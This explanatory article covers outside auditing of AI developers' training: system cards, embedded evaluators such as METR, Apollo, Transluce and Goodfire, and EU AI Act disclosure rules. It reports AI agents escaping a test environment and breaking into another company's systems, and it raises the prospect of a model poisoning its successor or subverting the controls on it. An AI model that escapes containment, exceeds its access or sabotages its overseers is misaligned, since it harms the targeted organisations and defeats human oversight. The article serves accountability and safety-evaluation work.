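The public sees very little of the training process. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. According to the card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the company trained the models on public internet data, data from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. An auditor couldn't identify any supplier from that description, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it a score of zero for disclosing how OpenAI acquired its data.

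Outside testers have traditionally received models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI says it gave o3's outside assessors early checkpoints as well as release candidates. Early checkpoints can help testers see when a behaviour appeared, but they still need the training data to find out why.

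Anthropic provided a different kind of evidence in 2025, when the nonprofit METR reviewed one of its risk reports. METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. These sources can show how a company works, but they are only as reliable as the people who supplied the information, and they don't let an auditor search the training data for a principal's name.

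Pressure for deeper access grew in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that a model used inside a company could poison its successor long before any public release.

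METR now has the broadest access of the embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal systems roughly as its own risk-assessment teams do. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR may be able to see at least some training data, since it isn't among those exclusions and Anthropic says evaluators might help the public assess training information it can't publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

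OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The resources it offers include "training and evaluation data", source code and checkpoints, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, but each evaluator gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
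| Apollo Research | Relevant code, datasets and checkpoints, and reward-based training runs with their scores | Whether models try to undermine controls |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reward-based run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
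| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Monitoring and correcting training runs |

Apollo's access comes closest to a process audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work at OpenAI for four months and study, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the agreement covers only certain models, periods and claims, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo could find poisoned examples in the datasets it receives, but a clean selection wouldn't show that the rest of the data was clean.

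Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce likewise says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The safety-case documents that Transluce can read are part of an OpenAI proposal to justify its training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It can direct an auditor to the relevant records, but the developer writes it, so the auditor needs those records to check it. None of the four assignments involves searching for loyalty to a particular person, company or state.

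All of this access is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic connect it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the two companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms of access.

The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose information about training, mostly to regulators. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on and, on request, give the European Commission's AI Office technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how they filtered it. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand further information and evaluate a model through an interface or its source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but the Act doesn't give other outside auditors a right to the training data or logs. Because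 the developer doesn't choose the Commission's experts, they are more independent than embedded evaluators, unless the suspected principal is a European government.
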